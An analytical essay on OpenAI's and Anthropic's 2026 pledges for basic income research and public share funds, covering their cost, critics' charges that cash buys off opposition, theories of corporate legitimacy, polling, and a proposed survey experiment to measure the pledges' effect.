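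Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, described the paper as communications work that provides cover for "regulatory nihilism", meaning a wish for no regulation at all (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). He argued that changes this large would need years of political effort, which nobody was making. If the industry was serious, he wrote, it should use its campaign money and lobbyists to get these ideas passed.

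The industry has used its campaign money differently. Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours the AI industry, has campaigned against Alex Bores, a New York politician who wrote the state's AI safety law. Its biggest donor is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman donated personally, but his donations are better evidence of what OpenAI's leaders want from government than a paper that doesn't commit the company to anything.

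OpenAI hasn't answered these charges directly. It presented the paper from the start as an invitation to discussion, and when it announced its grants in August it wrote that "these choices should not be made by technology companies alone". That is a reasonable reply to the complaint that one company was writing everybody's policy, but it does not address the lobbying. Anthropic has been more direct about money, writing that it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share", but like OpenAI it has not named a figure.

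The best defence of the companies is that someone had to start the discussion. Gardels, who edits Noema Magazine, admits that people should be wary of anything Big Tech proposes, but he thinks OpenAI's paper is more comprehensive than anything politicians have produced. Lucia Velasco, an economist who used to lead AI policy at a United Nations office, told Goldman that most governments still treat AI as a technology problem even though it is changing the whole economy. She called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the discussion but thought the paper should be taken seriously.

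Soribel Feliz, a former adviser in the US Senate, disputes part of this defence. She told Goldman that the Senate held nine AI policy forums while she worked there in 2023 and 2024, and that people had already made all the same suggestions. So legislators had heard the ideas and had not acted on them. If she is right, the companies did not put these remedies on the agenda, though they may have made them a higher priority. Similarly, Brookings lists better unemployment insurance, taxes on AI use and public wealth funds among ideas that elected officials, candidates and scholars were already promoting in 2026.

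The companies' self-interest also explains some of governments' slowness. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, and critics accuse it of trying to weaken other rules, so it can't blame politicians for all of the delay. But there is no sign that AI developers have lobbied against unemployment insurance reform or a basic income, and Congress could have modernised unemployment insurance after it broke down in 2020 without consulting them.

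### What $1,000 a month would cost

The companies' plans are least specific about money. Paying each of the roughly 267 million American adults $1,000 a month would cost $3.2 trillion a year. The table compares that cost with the sums now under discussion, using the mid-2026 valuations behind the share offers ($852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic) and Sanders's assumption that shares pay a 5 percent dividend.

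| Source of money | Amount | Per adult | Share of $3.2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research pledges by the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic | $450 million, once | $1.70, once | 0.01 percent |
| Dividends on 5 percent of OpenAI | $2.1 billion a year | $8 a year | 0.07 percent |
| Altman's 2021 tax of 2.5 percent, applied only to OpenAI and Anthropic | $45 billion a year | $170 a year | 1.4 percent |
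| Dividends on Sanders's $7 trillion fund | $350 billion a year | $1,300 a year | 11 percent |

The research pledges would pay for a national basic income for about 74 minutes. They are meant to buy information, and at that size they are weak evidence of a company's willingness to pay for the basic income itself. The dividends in the table are also optimistic, because OpenAI is losing money and 5 percent of its shares would currently pay nothing.

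Raising $3.2 trillion would require taxing much more than AI companies. Altman's tax, at 2.5 percent, would need a base of $128 trillion in companies and land. Anthropic lists a national consumption tax as one option. Americans spend roughly $21 trillion a year, so that tax would have to take about 15 percent of everything they buy. People on low incomes would pay it too, which would cancel out part of their basic income. Until the companies propose tax rates, nobody can tell whether they are offering to pay for a basic income or for a small fraction of it.

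The $3.2 trillion is a gross figure. The net cost would be lower, because someone who pays $12,000 more in tax and gets $12,000 back is no worse off. Paying fewer people would cut the cost much further. At 10 percent unemployment, about 17 million Americans would be out of work, and giving only them $1,000 a month would cost about $205 billion a year. Sanders's fund could cover that if its expected dividends came in. The lower cost is a strong argument for Anthropic's approach of starting with people who have lost their jobs, although under that approach someone who takes a poorly paid job could lose the payment.

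The cost also depends on how much AI changes the economy. Anthropic published growth scenarios in September 2026. In the most extreme, described in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), the economy in 2030 would be about a third larger than without AI, and workers' share of income would fall from 60 to 45 percent. Workers as a group would then earn no more than they would without AI, since 45 percent of 1.33 is 60 percent of 1, and all of the extra income would go to the owners of capital.

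Suppose the economy would have been worth $35 trillion without AI. In the extreme scenario, the owners' income would rise from $14 trillion to about $25.7 trillion. A government that taxed away 27 percent of this $11.7 trillion increase could pay every adult $1,000 a month, and the owners would still be far richer than without AI. A basic income is therefore affordable in this scenario, provided that the government can tax the gains before the owners move them abroad or use their wealth to defeat the tax.

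## Does the funding make people more willing to accept AI?

No known study has measured whether paying for basic income research makes people more willing to accept AI. In polls from the months after the 2026 pledges, far more Americans had a negative view of AI than a positive one. Opinion might have been worse without the money, so the polls don't show whether the funding helped. The funding could plausibly win over some people and annoy others, and a survey experiment costing about $100,000 could show which effect is larger.

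### How research money could win approval

A developer that funds basic income research admits that its product may put people out of work and offers to help find a remedy. People who already expect job losses learn only that the company is doing something about them, and may conclude that it takes its duties seriously. This judgment that a company is doing the right thing is called moral legitimacy. People who had not expected job losses learn about the harm and the remedy together, and the harm may make the stronger impression.

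Suppose 70 percent of people already expect AI to cause job losses, and their approval of the company rises by 4 points when they hear about its basic income research, while approval among the other 30 percent falls by 12 points. Overall approval then drops by 0.8 points. If 80 percent already expect the losses, it rises by 0.8 points. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the effect on approval can depend on what people already believe. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October survey of more than 7,300 American adults, who expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to add jobs. A warning about job losses probably hurts a developer's approval less now than it would have in 2016, because fewer people would find it surprising.

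Basic income could also give AI developers pragmatic legitimacy, meaning support based on self-interest, among people who expect to receive money. But research grants reach too few people for this to matter nationally. Even the Texas and Illinois trial paid only 3,000 people, and most of them received very little.

Companies can also build symbolic links with widely respected values and people, hoping to share in the respect, as Palazzo and Scherer (2006) describe in *Corporate Legitimacy as Deliberation*. Four of the six researchers who wrote the main paper on the Texas and Illinois trial work at universities. A reader who sees their names beside OpenAI's may come to think of OpenAI as public-spirited, which would increase its moral legitimacy.

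Funding basic income research may do less for a developer's legitimacy than it seems. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler, 2026) disputes the idea that people rely mainly on signs that others approve of an organisation, and proposes that they also consider how well it fits the category they have put it in. Someone who thinks of OpenAI as a software company might find its interest in poverty odd, however distinguished the economists involved, while someone who thinks of it as a charity might find it natural.

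A company also can't control what respected people say. *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (Gamboa, 2026) reports that Anthropic collaborated with Pope Leo XIV while he was writing an encyclical on AI, in which he calls for stricter regulation. Bella DeVaan, who studies the donations of the very rich at the progressive Institute for Policy Studies and is sceptical of AI companies' giving, also wants stricter regulation.

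Research on life after job loss could also make the loss seem inevitable. If universities, newspapers and governments keep asking how displaced workers will live, people may stop asking whether companies should displace them and argue only about the size of the payment. AI developers would then have cognitive legitimacy, because hardly anyone would think of an alternative to displacement. Palazzo and Scherer doubt that a company can gain this legitimacy deliberately, because people grant it mostly without thinking. Companies can influence it only indirectly, and it may collapse once people notice the attempt.

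There is little sign that Americans have stopped questioning AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64 percent held this view in an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. People can object to the speed of a change and still believe that nobody can stop it, but if they object, they are still questioning it.

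### Goodwill as insurance

The benefit to a company may come years after the gift. In 2005 the management scholar Paul Godfrey proposed that corporate giving works like insurance. When a company gives money to causes that bring it no business, people conclude that it means well. If it later faces a lawsuit or a fine, they are more likely to treat the offence as a mistake, so they punish the company less. This goodwill is a form of moral legitimacy because it depends on what people think of the company's character.

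*The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value* (Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen, 2009) tested the idea on 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. It used an event study, which compares how a share price moved around a piece of news with how it would normally have moved. If a company's shares usually follow the market but fall 3 percent on the day of the news while the market falls 1 percent, the news probably accounts for the other 2 percentage points.

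A 2009 study found that companies had some protection when bad news came if they had supported society at large or groups they did not trade with, but good works aimed at their trading partners gave them none. Anthropic's $200 million for research on jobs and income is closer to the protective kind. In the same week, it also announced $150 million for Claude Corps, which will place 1,000 people trained to use its Claude models in at least 400 nonprofits. Each nonprofit gets $10,000 and free credits to use Claude, and so becomes a user of Anthropic's product. If the 2009 result holds for AI companies, Claude Corps should protect Anthropic less per dollar than the research does.

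As with the risk of a new tax, even slight protection against a scandal would justify the cost to shareholders. At Anthropic's mid-2026 valuation of $965 billion, a scandal that cut the company's value by 2 percent would cost them $19.3 billion. If goodwill from the research fund reduced that loss by one-hundredth, it would save them $193 million, almost the whole pledge.

The 2009 study is weaker evidence about AI than the numbers suggest. Companies chose how much to give, and well-run companies may both give more and handle lawsuits better. Share prices also reflect the damage investors expect, which is only partly a measure of public anger.

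Goodwill of this kind works best when people can believe the harm was an accident, which would also be a problem in the case of job losses. Dario Amodei has forecast them publicly, and a company that profited from them would be selling its product as intended. His warnings may earn credit for honesty now, but they would make it harder to claim later that the losses were an accident.

### The charge that cash buys off opposition

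Critics described the most troubling of these possibilities before the trial had paid anyone. In February 2016, a month after Sam Altman offered to fund a study, Evgeny Morozov's *Silicon Valley talks a good game on 'basic income'* called basic income a "Trojan horse" for technology companies. Morozov argued that supporting it would let them look caring while they removed obstacles to their expansion, such as employment regulation and questions about who owns people's data. He thought the prospect of a payment might also make a revolt against automation less likely and make insecure work, such as driving for Uber, look less frightening. Jathan Sadowski made a similar argument that year.

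Douglas Rushkoff, a writer on digital culture, strongly supported basic income until Uber invited him to speak at its headquarters. *How Silicon Valley Came to Support Universal Basic Income* (Rushkoff, 2018) describes how he attacked the company for destroying the taxi trade and an employee answered, "What about UBI?" He came to see basic income as a way for such companies to carry on as before. In his account, they squeeze workers and customers until neither can afford the service, the government gives those people cash, and the cash flows back to the companies. He called the payments "hush money" and asked, "Why bother signing up for the revolution if our bellies are full?"

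The argument is that people who lose their income to AI have the strongest reason to organise against the companies that own it, and a modest payment removes the most urgent part of that reason. The owners would meanwhile keep the machines and the profits, so their advantage would grow every year. By the time the recipients wanted more than an allowance, they would have no jobs to strike from. The research doesn't have to be biased for this to work, because a sound trial showing that people can manage on $1,000 a month would help persuade the public to accept the arrangement. The donors don't have to be cynical either, and Rushkoff allows that some supporters may be naive.

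The Texas and Illinois trial partly tests the claim that cash makes people politically quiet. Three years of payments did not change how recipients took part in politics and hardly changed their views on policy. But these recipients had not lost their jobs to AI and had no particular reason to be angry with the donors. An accountant who lost her job to AI and knows that an AI company is paying her might feel grateful or insulted.

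The same trial provides little evidence that the money would flow straight back to technology companies. Nearly half of recipients' extra spending went to everyday goods and services such as food and transport. Rushkoff was thinking of Uber and Amazon, which sell to households. An AI developer would get some of the money from subscriptions and some indirectly, from shops and landlords that pay for its models.

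Technology companies have also offered to share ownership, which the critics thought they would avoid. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports that, besides Altman's offer of shares to the government and Anthropic's fund, Elon Musk has promised one share of his rocket company SpaceX to every child in America. Rushkoff had asked companies like Uber to give 10 percent of their shares to their workers and another 10 percent to towns and cities. By one press estimate, Anthropic's fund and its earlier pledges also total about 20 percent.

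But Rushkoff wanted people to have control as well as dividends, and his criticism still applies on that point. Anthropic would run its own fund, and a child with one share has no real say in SpaceX, so recipients of either gift would share in the profits but could not stop a product launch.

### Two replies to the critics

Some people on the left support basic income because they think it would weaken companies. In *Basic Income as a Socialist Project*, the sociologist Erik Olin Wright (2005) asked how a guaranteed income could form part of a broad socialist challenge to capitalism. The usual answer is that people who can live without wages can refuse bad jobs, so employers have to offer better ones. The income also supports people on strike. If 10,000 strikers each receive $1,000 a month, their union needs to raise $10 million less each month.

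The Economic Security Project's *Guaranteed Income and Worker Power* (2021) calls guaranteed income a permanent strike fund. It notes that the American government paid out roughly $850 billion in unrestricted cash during the pandemic and that tens of thousands of workers were considering strikes in the autumn of 2021, but suggests only that the cash may have been part of the cause. Low-paid workers' wages were also rising quickly as jobs came back, which would have strengthened strikers even without the government's cash.

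Academic researchers are more doubtful. *Exit strategy or exit trap* (2021) questions whether the option of leaving gives power to people in precarious jobs, as advocates claim. The trial in Texas and Illinois supports this doubt, since recipients did not end up with better jobs. A worker also gains little leverage from being able to quit if AI can do her job, so the argument about bargaining power is weakest in the case AI developers are preparing for. Cash could still give people time to campaign for new laws, but recipients in the trial did not become more or less active in politics.

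The other reply is that a policy can be good no matter who recommends it. Food aid, for example, feeds people even though supermarkets gain from it. BIEN, an international network of basic income supporters, took Morozov's concerns seriously but answered that it was premature to dismiss the technology elite's efforts out of hand.

Despite his headline, Morozov makes a case for basic income on two conditions: the welfare state must survive, with generous spending on health and education, and taxes must cover financial transactions and the ownership of patents and data. The developers' 2026 plans come closer to meeting the first condition than he predicted. Anthropic's framework would extend unemployment insurance and create public jobs in care and education, and the OpenAI Foundation lists public services among the possible uses of new revenue. His complaint about taxes still holds, because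 neither company has named a rate it would pay.

The two replies do not answer every criticism of the research programme, because a sound policy can still distract attention from a better one. The critics' case would be strongest if developers kept funding studies of cash payments while lobbying against shared control of their companies.

### How seeking approval can backfire

Ashforth and Gibbs (1990) warn in *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation* that an organisation seeking legitimacy can make itself look worse by "protesting too much". They describe a clumsy actor that seems heavy-handed or insensitive, a nervous actor that seems intolerant or evasive, and an overacting actor that exaggerates its virtues or overreacts to its faults.

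Each of these could describe an AI developer in 2026. A company would be clumsy if it boasted of replacing office workers and announced a gift to them in the same month. Anthropic's silence on who will oversee its share fund could strike people as evasive, although it may not have decided yet. People may think OpenAI is overacting if they hear that it wants a new social contract and then learn that it has not said what it would pay.

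Ashforth and Gibbs also warn of vicious circles, in which a company's attempt to gain legitimacy arouses suspicion, the company responds with a bigger gesture, and people become more suspicious still. Anthropic pledged $200 million in June and 5 percent of its shares in October, and the coverage was at least as wary in October as in June. This could be a vicious circle, but Anthropic may also have had more to give because its value had risen.

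Palazzo and Scherer think that appealing to people's self-interest wins over only particular groups, and only for a while. They also think modern societies are too diverse for any company to rely on being taken for granted. That leaves moral legitimacy, which a company can earn only by arguing for its conduct in public and listening to the replies. On this view, people should judge a company by how it makes decisions as well as by what it gives away.

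By that standard, the size of the 2026 pledges matters less than who decides how to spend them. OpenAI invited ideas from the public, but the company chose which projects to pay for. Altman's meeting with Senator Bernie Sanders was private. A developer could go further by letting a panel of citizens or a public agency choose the research questions, and by publicly explaining why it rejected any of their advice.

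DeVaan would object even to this. "The fox can't guard the henhouse," she told Gamboa, adding that the public must decide what AI companies owe it. Palazzo and Scherer want companies to take a larger part in political debate, whereas DeVaan wants governments to regulate AI companies more strictly and do their own research on AI. A company that earned its legitimacy through public argument would still be a powerful participant, with more money than anyone else taking part.

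### The public

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys about AI, because wording can change the results a good deal. All five found more negative views than positive ones. In a Pew Research Center survey, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. Gallup also found that only 9 percent had a positive view.

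Opinion was also getting worse after the first pledges. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll from 18 to 21 September, about three months after Anthropic's research pledge. In October, the index in the survey Berkowitz reports was 42 out of 100, which is more negative than positive. Johnson (2026) writes in a Time opinion article, *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, that most voters do not trust the leaders of AI companies to act in society's best interests.

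None of this shows that the pledges failed, because no poll can show what people would have thought without them. The cash trials have a control group for this reason. National polls are also too small to detect the change one would expect. Suppose one adult in ten heard about the pledges, and their approval of AI companies rose by 5 points as a result. National approval would rise by half a point. To tell that apart from chance, a pollster would have to interview about 77,000 people before the pledges and another 77,000 afterwards.

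The polls rule out a large effect on general opinion, unless some other event in the same months made opinion much worse. The 43-point gap between concern and excitement is too wide for any research grant to have closed.

Journalists mostly presented the money as a response to hostility. The National put the "growing AI backlash" in its headline about the share fund. *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* (Rao, 2026) described the gift in the context of a coming share sale and increasingly negative public reactions to AI. Readers learned about the gift and a possible motive for it together, so many may have given the company less credit for it.

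Jennifer Blatz, who runs an education nonprofit called StriveTogether, told Gamboa that she was thrilled to be hosting two Claude Corps fellows. DeVaan, whose organisation was not among the hosts named in the article, doubted that any AI company would set aside enough for everyone its products affect. Two people are too few to generalise from, but pragmatic legitimacy would produce this difference, because it rests on people approving of organisations that benefit them. A host nonprofit's approval may be short-lived, because Anthropic will decide after a year whether to continue the programme.

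Organised labour could matter more than either, since unions speak for many of the people who might lose work. Dolores Huerta, the labour leader on OpenAI's advisory board, argued for larger gifts before the 2026 pledges. That doesn't mean she approves of the pledges, and one organiser can't speak for working members.

### Lawmakers

Politicians have more direct reasons than the public to welcome the money. A senator who would rather not tax AI companies can say that research is under way and Congress should wait for the results. Anthropic prefers to publish findings at milestones, which shortens the time this excuse would last, but a five-year pilot would still provide it for most of a six-year Senate term. No member of Congress is known to have used the research this way.

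In YouGov's September poll, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans. A Democratic politician who praised an AI company's generosity would risk annoying about half of the party's voters, while a Republican would risk annoying a smaller share.

Sanders is the clearest example of a politician who met with an AI developer and gave nothing in return. After his meeting with Altman, he kept asking for 50 percent. A politician like Sanders can treat an offer of 5 percent as an admission that the public deserves a share, and then argue about the amount. Such offers can therefore strengthen the case for regulation.

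Officials who write detailed rules may be easier to influence because they depend on outside groups for information. Marianne Bertrand and her co-authors traced companies' influence through nonprofits' comments on federal rules. That influence came through what officials read and did not require anyone to admire the companies.

### Staff and investors

Employees may need reassurance more than any other audience. Rushkoff (2017), in *Tech Firm's Push For Universal Basic Income Is Self-Serving*, recalls an Uber employee asking whether a basic income would let the company keep going. In his later account, the staff shared his worries about the damage they were doing. They seemed to see the payments as an answer to a moral problem as much as an economic one. One talk at one company, retold by a critic, is thin evidence, but it suggests that promising a remedy can reassure the people who build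 a product even if the remedy never reaches the people the product harms.

Anthropic tells its staff and investors that it might make choices that conflict with its commercial interests. Daniela Amodei, its president, told Gamboa that "people who like that really like us" and that people who don't like it choose not to work with the company. She also said that the company's research and business teams run separately, and that it wants to be open when its research shows AI doing harm.

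If she is right, selection partly explains the approval among Anthropic's staff and investors. People who value the pledges join or invest, and others go elsewhere, so a survey of employees would show strong support even if the pledges had changed nobody's mind. Selection can still help the company, since employees who believe in its mission may stay longer, but it would not make anyone outside more willing to accept AI.

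Investors also have a financial interest in regulators leaving their company alone. The insurance study is the best evidence on how they respond, and economists could repeat it for publicly traded AI developers. They would measure how far each company's shares fell after lawsuits or new regulations, and whether the shares of companies with a record of giving fell less. With only a handful of companies to compare, they would need many years of bad news to draw firm conclusions.

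### An experiment that would measure the effect

*Legitimacy Judgment Formation as Deliberation* used experiments to study how people judge companies that avoid tax. The same approach would suit research funding. A pollster would recruit 20,000 adults and randomly assign each to read one of five short texts, with 4,000 people per text.

| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| Neutral | A description of an AI company and its products |
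| Warning | The same, plus the company's forecast that AI may replace many workers |
| Company research | The warning, plus the company's $200 million for research on income and jobs |
| Public research | The warning, plus the same research paid for by a federal agency |
| Criticism | The company research text, plus a critic's reply that companies can't define their own duties |

Comparing the warning group with the neutral group would show how much admitting harm damages a company's standing. Comparing the company research group with the warning group would show how much of that loss the funding reverses. If people responded just as well to publicly funded research, the research itself would explain the improvement, and the company would gain little from paying for it. The criticism group would show how much of the improvement remains after a hostile news report.

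Everyone would then answer the same questions. The main one, registered in advance, would be whether they support a law to slow the replacement of workers by AI. Others would measure each kind of legitimacy: whether people expect to benefit from the company, think it is doing the right thing, and believe anyone could prevent the job losses. Because people can answer a survey without acting on their views, the researchers should also offer them the chance to send a real message to their senator for or against such a law.

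If about half of each group supported the law, the margin of error on the difference between any two groups would be 2.2 points, small enough to detect a modest change of opinion. At $5 a person, the survey would cost $100,000, or 0.05% of Anthropic's research fund. A university or public agency should pay for it, since AI developers have a stake in the answer.

Testing the insurance idea would take a second stage. A month later, half of each group would read that the company's product had led to 5,000 layoffs, and the researchers would check whether approval fell less among those who had read about the research money. That means comparing two differences, each between groups of 2,000 people, so the margin of error would be about 4.4 points even if nobody dropped out. Cutting it to 2.2 points would take four times as many people.

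A survey makes people read news of the pledges that many would otherwise miss, so it overstates the effect of that news in ordinary life. The researchers could correct for this by asking the neutral group whether they had already heard of the pledges. If the text moved opinion by 5 points and one person in ten had heard of the pledges, the national effect would be about half a point.

Measuring the effect on lawmakers and potential employees would require separate experiments. A nonprofit could send briefings on AI and jobs to the more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States, mention company-funded basic income research in half of the briefings, and record who replied or asked for a meeting. Researchers could ask computer science graduates to choose between pairs of job offers that differ in salary and in whether the employer funds such research. If graduates would accept $2,000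 a year less to work for an employer that does, a company that funds the research and hires 1,000 of them would save $2 million a year. Salary savings alone would then take 100 years to cover a $200 million fund.
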